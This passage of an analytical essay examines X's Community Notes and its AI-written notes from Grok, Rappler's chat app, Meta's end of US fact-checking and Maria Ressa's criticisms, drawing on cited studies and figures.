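Notes reduce reposting once people can see them. The columns differ because notes appear after a delay. If a note nearly halves later reposts but cuts the total by only 11.6 per cent, about three-quarters of the reposts must have come before it. Notes that appeared sooner after a post had larger effects.

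These figures are from 2023, but delay was still a problem in June 2026. X now gives AI programs that write notes several lists of posts that may need one. On the largest and fastest list, according to Miller and colleagues, the median post was about three hours old when it was added. Many proposed notes are never shown to readers. Miller and colleagues also report that in the same month X displayed about 10 per cent of the human-written notes that had enough ratings to be judged or already had a verdict. Raters had rejected 9 per cent, and the rest were undecided. Some of the hidden notes were no doubt wrong or unnecessary, so these figures don't measure how many falsehoods go uncorrected. Still, "very quickly corrected" is a poor description of a system that often shows no note and usually shows one only after most of the sharing is over.

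Notes don't seem to reduce later misleading posts by the users they correct either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports that corrected users' later posts drew fewer reposts in the first week, but finds no significant change over the full four weeks.

Community Notes also depends partly on the profession Musk expects to shrink. Miller and colleagues summarise work by Borenstein and others, who found that notes on already documented falsehoods were twice as likely as other notes to cite fact-checkers. They also cite Zhao and Naaman, who found that the crowd is faster than professionals but tends to build on their work for common topics. This evidence suggests that notes are a useful addition to professional news, but would be less useful if newsrooms and fact-checkers closed, because contributors would lose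 some of their best sources.

### Grok as writer and fact-checker

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own staff run AI programs that propose notes. Human contributors' ratings still determine which notes appear. By September 2026, the number of notes X displayed each day, from people and AI together, had risen by 86 per cent.

Li and Bakker, at MIT, ran one of these programs for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, after the researchers allowed for differences between raters and between notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13 per cent against 18 per cent of the human notes. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users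 had flagged it, so the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

X's own program, the Community Writer, operates on a much larger scale. It uses two versions of Grok, one trained on what contributors had previously found helpful. In June 2026 it produced 52 per cent of the notes X displayed. Since February, X has also had Grok draft some notes that contributors then improve through ratings and suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

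This is closer to Musk's AI news model than anything he could point to in Cannes. But the program is trained to write notes that raters will like, and Miller and colleagues also measure its success by ratings. Raters may approve a well-written note without opening its sources. The danger is greatest where AI wrote all the notes and people only chose among them, as on 42 per cent of the posts with a displayed note. Li and Bakker's ratings also don't establish accuracy, though raters said the AI notes cited better sources. The advantage was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, where there may be no authoritative source to find.

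Users can also ask Grok directly, by replying to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?" X counts these questions as a sign that the post may need a note, but people can read Grok's answer without raters from both camps approving it first. Few of the notes that the Community Writer drafts get through the extra steps. In June 2026 it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from the largest list X offers to AI writers. It submitted notes on 8,981 of these, and X displayed notes on 946. The program discards any draft that raters seem unlikely to approve, including accurate ones, so these figures do not measure its error rate. A user who asks Grok directly gets the speed that Musk claimed as X's advantage, but the answer has not gone through this selection or been judged by the crowd.

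### Rappler's own app

Ressa's alternative is to move the conversation elsewhere. Poynter (2024) reported that, in a briefing after her Sarajevo talk, she said that after eight years she was tired of "begging tech to change". Rappler had introduced its own chat app, Rappler Communities, in December 2023. It uses Matrix, an open protocol for encrypted messaging that lets separately run servers exchange messages, as email does. Rappler connected the app to its news site's login, and Ressa offered the technology to other organisations. She wants a "federated news system", in which each newsroom can host its own community and no algorithm manipulates users' emotions to hold their attention.

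In Sarajevo, Ressa called the app a bet. She expected the rest of the internet to fill with so much junk that Filipinos would turn to the app for reliable information about floods or candidates. Rappler was preparing it for the 2025 Philippine elections.

The design removes the ranking system that Ressa blames for spreading lies, and it puts reporters in the same place as eyewitnesses. That could preserve what was useful about Twitter during typhoons. It does less to meet the other conditions for a wise crowd, because people in a chat still read one another's messages before they write, and a news site's readers are probably less diverse than X's users. Encryption protects people who have reason to fear their government, but it also prevents fact-checkers from seeing a rumour in a private room unless a member shows it to them.

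## Meta's end to outside fact-checking in the United States and Ressa's wider charge

While Rappler was developing its own app, Meta was still paying it to check posts on Facebook. Meta sent its fact-checking partners posts that users had reported or its software had flagged, and partners could also choose posts themselves. In the first week of January 2025, PolitiFact, a US partner owned by the Poynter Institute, checked a false Facebook post about a second attack in New Orleans. The fact-checkers' ratings included "false", "altered" and "missing context". Meta added a label to the post that linked to the fact-checkers' article, but reduced the post's reach only for the harsher ratings. Its software also searched for copies of the claim and labelled those. Accounts that repeatedly posted false claims lost reach for everything they posted. Users could correct a post or appeal, and the fact-checkers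 could then withdraw the rating.

Meta wrote these rules and imposed the penalties. It also exempted politicians' own statements from fact-checking, although Ressa and Muratov had demanded in 2022 that companies stop exempting the powerful.

### What Meta announced

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg said in a video that Meta would end the programme in the United States, where it had ten partners, and have users write notes as they do on X. Meta also relaxed its rules on what people may say about immigration and gender. According to Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark*, Meta would stop scanning most new posts for violations and rely more on users to report them.

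Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. He also said, as Fortune (2025) reported, that moderation had led to "too many mistakes" and too much censorship. But Meta's own systems and reviewers, not the fact-checkers, made most of those mistakes. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote the same day that one or two in every ten of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. Meta could have corrected these errors without ending fact-checking.

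### Ressa's safety argument

Ressa told AFP in Manila the next day that "extremely dangerous times" lay ahead for journalism, democracy and social media users. According to The Star's *Nobel winner Ressa tells AFP 'dangerous times' ahead*, she said Zuckerberg was "completely wrong" to call the decision a free-speech issue, and that only someone who wanted money and power could call it that. She said journalists have standards and ethics, and that Facebook was getting rid of them, which would lead to a "world without facts" that would suit a dictator.

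In a statement, Rappler said it was "appalled" that Zuckerberg had disparaged fact-checkers and called it opportunistic to let harmful content spread in the name of free speech. It planned to stay in the Philippine fact-checking programme for as long as Meta kept it, especially in an election year. Rappler told AFP that the American decision was "just the beginning".

The phrase "world without facts" was an exaggeration, since Meta had ended the programme in one country and fact-checkers there could still publish. Ressa made a better argument at the Vatican on 25 January in her speech *Jubilee of the World of Communications* (Ressa, 2025). She asked her listeners to imagine that their hall had no safety measures and was built of corroded materials. People in a building can't inspect its beams, and an owner can save money by neglecting them, so the law sets standards. Users similarly can't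 see how a platform ranks posts, and the damage can reach people who have never used it.

The comparison fits fact-checking less well than some other safety measures. An inspector can measure the load on a beam without judging anyone's opinions, but a fact-checker judges what somebody has said. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), Maarten Schenk of Lead Stories, a fact-checking organisation, said that only America seemed to regard "adding information" as censorship. That defends labels well, but Meta also cut the reach of labelled posts. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed Meta's changes as close to its own recommendations. The programme did raise a free-speech issue, and Ressa would have done better to argue that the limits on reach were worth it.

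In the same speech she compared fact-checking to a finger in a dam that is about to collapse, which is closer to her usual view of it as a stopgap.

Ressa's gravest example is Myanmar, where she says separate investigations by the United Nations and Meta's own team in 2018 found that Facebook had enabled genocide. As she tells it, the case is strong evidence that a platform's neglect can lead to deaths. But it mainly concerns incitement to violence, which Meta's rules prohibit and its staff and software are supposed to remove. So it bears more on Meta's decisions to relax its rules and scan fewer posts than on the end of American fact-checking. False rumours can also set off violence, and the fact-checkers' open letter to Zuckerberg, which VERA Files republished, warned that ending the programme worldwide could lead to mob violence and even genocide in vulnerable countries.

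### Rappler's interest in the programme

Rappler stood to lose money if Meta extended its decision to the Philippines. Many of the decision's other prominent critics were also Meta's fact-checking partners, including PolitiFact, VERA Files and AFP, which disclosed its partnership in its report on Ressa.

Ressa had discussed this relationship in Sarajevo in June 2024. According to Poynter's transcript, she thanked Meta and TikTok for funding fact-checking, then told them, "you just wanted distance from actually doing the work yourself." The audience of fact-checkers applauded. "We're frenemies," she added. She said that she had stepped back from Rappler's editorial side in 2020 and that her colleague Gemma Mendoza dealt with Meta. She asked Meta not to let her remarks affect Rappler.

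Ressa had insulted Meta while it was paying Rappler, so it is hard to dismiss her as a contractor protecting her income. But her criticism complicates her defence of the programme. If Meta was paying outsiders to avoid responsibility, the programme may have helped it put off the changes to ranking that she considers more important. She told the fact-checkers that "we were created by the tech companies" and asked the companies to go on funding them. Because the fact-checkers depended on this funding, Meta could end much of their work with one announcement, as it did in the United States seven months later.

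Her two positions are compatible if the programme was a poor arrangement but still better than nothing. That depends on whether the labels worked.

### Do labels work, and were the fact-checkers biased?

Zuckerberg was right that many Americans distrust fact-checkers. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70 per cent of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29 per cent of Democrats. But warning labels can work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), Martel and Rand pooled data from 21 experiments, which had 14,133 participants in total. Participants judged true and false news posts, and were randomly assigned to see either warnings on most of the false ones or no warnings.

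| | Reduction in belief in false posts | Reduction in sharing of false posts |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Participants with low trust in fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

These are large effects for a line of text, but participants were reading headlines in a survey and saying what they would share. On a real platform, many people see a false post before anyone has checked it. Pennycook and colleagues also found, in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), that putting warnings on some false headlines made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate. The experiments show that labels are useful on the posts that have them, but they can't show how much falsehood the programme prevented overall.

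The evidence for bias is weaker than the evidence for distrust. Zuckerberg gave no figures in his announcement. Meta's American partners had to follow a code that requires nonpartisanship, though that doesn't guarantee they did. Conservatives may well have received more "false" ratings, but this could also happen if they posted more falsehoods. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes* (2025), Renault, Mosleh and Rand report that users of X, where notes need cross-party approval, flagged as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Because the imbalance exists even without professional fact-checkers, an imbalance in their ratings would not prove bias. They could still have been biased in which claims they chose to check or how they rated borderline cases.

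### Meta's results since the change

In its enforcement report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that its mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of content views to 0.07–0.08 per cent. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

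Measured only against Meta's current rules, this looks like a good trade for the company, with far fewer mistakes and only slightly more harmful content. A post about immigrants that Meta had just decided to allow would not appear in these percentages. They also don't measure falsehood, which is what the fact-checkers worked on.

The best evidence for that concerns the user-written notes that replaced outside fact-checks. Meta said in September 2026 that more than 1.4 million contributors had written over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the United States had seen one that July. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference in human effort, because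 Meta's software labels copies of a claim automatically, whereas users have to write and rate a note for each post. The number of labeled posts is still relevant, because what matters to someone who sees a copy of a hoax is whether that copy has a label.

Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the American fact-checking programme. It is probably comparing notes with individual fact-checks and leaving out the copies its software labelled afterwards. If it is counting those copies, the claim is hard to reconcile with the European figures. Fifty thousand notes in about a year and a half is roughly a hundred a day, while the European labels come to about 135,000 a day. Even if Meta now publishes notes at several times that average rate, the implied American fact-checking rate would be half of that, which is still tiny beside the European figure.

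In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) independently measured how many posts debunked by AFP's US bureau since April 2025 had a note. Only 3.0 per cent of those on Instagram did, against 20.5 per cent on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Mantzarlis formerly directed the International Fact-Checking Network. His sample contains only what AFP chose to check, so users may be correcting other falsehoods. Meta points out that its system is newer than X's. But if a note reduces sharing by a quarter, as labels did in the experiments, notes on 3 per cent of these posts would reduce their total sharing by less than 1 per cent.

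Meta also does not limit the distribution of posts with notes, as Kaplan told Fox News before the American launch. Notes on X reduced reposting in 2023, so a correction can reduce sharing by persuasion alone. But Meta has dropped the part of its old programme that reduced a falsehood's reach even among people who believed it, and reach is what matters most to Ressa.

### The programme outside the United States

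Meta still runs the programme outside the United States but wants to replace it. On 9 September 2026 the company announced that it was testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. During the test the public can't see the notes and fact-checking continues. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta hopes that notes will eventually end the need for fact-checkers but has given no date. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes often rely on fact-checks. Mündges complains that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

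Rappler's prediction that the American decision was just the beginning therefore looks reasonable, though Meta has moved slowly. The Philippines is not among the test countries. *No letup in truth telling for VERA Files* (Tordesillas, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Meta told VERA Files, another Philippine partner, that its agreement was unchanged, though this assurance covered only that year.

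The Philippine government has meanwhile pressed Meta over other harms. In August 2026 the presidential palace said it had no plan to ban Facebook "for now" (Sarabia, *Palace says no Facebook ban for now*, 2026). On 24 November, after months of official demands for faster action, the government and Meta signed an agreement on scams, AI-generated deepfakes and child exploitation (Newsbytes.PH, *DICT, Meta sign online safety deal after months of talks*, 2026). The agreement may protect many Filipinos, but it does not replace independent fact-checking of their politicians.

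### From negligence to alliance

In Sarajevo in 2024, Ressa accused the companies of putting profit before safety but still addressed them as partners who might help if she appealed to their consciences. Since then she has increasingly accused them of sharing power with authoritarian politicians.

She made the new charge in PBS's *Maria Ressa on Trump 2nd Term* (2026), a February interview about a report by The Nerve, a research group linked to Rappler. The report, *Narrative warfare and the breakdown of reality*, covers the first 100 days of Trump's second term. It counts 143 executive orders and treats them as "content triggers" as well as policy. According to the report, the administration issues an order, influencers reinterpret it for their followers, and ranking systems reward the most emotional versions. Ressa said that independent creators drew 66 per cent of the engagement on TikTok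 and mainstream media 32 per cent. These figures show who held people's attention, but not whether the creators' posts were false or whether the government had organised them.

Ressa told PBS that the biggest change since 2016 was "the fusion of state with big tech", and her example was Facebook. She said the company had safety measures by 2024 but then took them down, including fact-checking, and Americans voted with "more propaganda than facts". This order of events is wrong, because Meta announced the end of fact-checking two months after the November 2024 election. The decision can't have affected that election, though it could be evidence of how Meta responded to the result.

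Her book *The Fight Back* (Ressa, 2026), published in October, places the platforms within a larger crisis. According to the publisher's summary, technology companies have destroyed the information ecosystem, the United States is dismantling the international order it built, and powerful people answer to no one. The book offers citizens 100 actions under ten goals. Ressa also used stronger language in interviews, speaking in September of a "tech coup in plain sight" (Democracy Now!, *Nobel Laureate Maria Ressa on Trump's Media Ban*, 2026). In Myska (2026), *We Face a 'Tech Coup' and an 'Information Armageddon'*, an interview for Zeteo UK, she called the merger of technology and state power "the authoritarian stack" and asked for laws to protect citizens from manipulation.

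At McGill University in Montreal on 23 October, she compared Zuckerberg with Duterte, who is in custody in The Hague on charges of crimes against humanity. *The social media landscape looks grim* (DeWolf, 2026) reports her point that Duterte now has to answer to a court, while Zuckerberg, who sits on Trump's advisory committee on technology, answers to nobody. This is fairer than her earlier claim that Zuckerberg is the bigger dictator. When the PBS interviewer pointed out that Duterte had admitted to having death squads, she cited Myanmar, but failing to stop killers is different from sending them, even if more people die.

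The charge of alliance fits Musk best. He spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign and then worked in his administration. The administration has also acted against the kind of staff Musk dismissed. In December 2025 the State Department told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or online safety, and to seek to refuse anyone they judged complicit in censoring Americans.

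Zuckerberg's case is less clear, because he may have given in to Trump out of fear. Trump had threatened to retaliate against him, and Platformer attributes the January 2025 decision to fear of this as well as frustration with high error rates. His later seat on the advisory committee is consistent with an alliance, but a frightened executive might accept one too. Stronger regulation, Ressa's remedy, could restrain platforms that abandon safety work because their owners share a politician's aims, but if they abandon it because a politician can hurt them, a law that gives officials more power over platforms could make the problem worse. Requiring platforms to publish data and open their systems to researchers carries less of that risk than giving officials power over what people see, so Ressa's programme would be safer if it relied mainly on such requirements.
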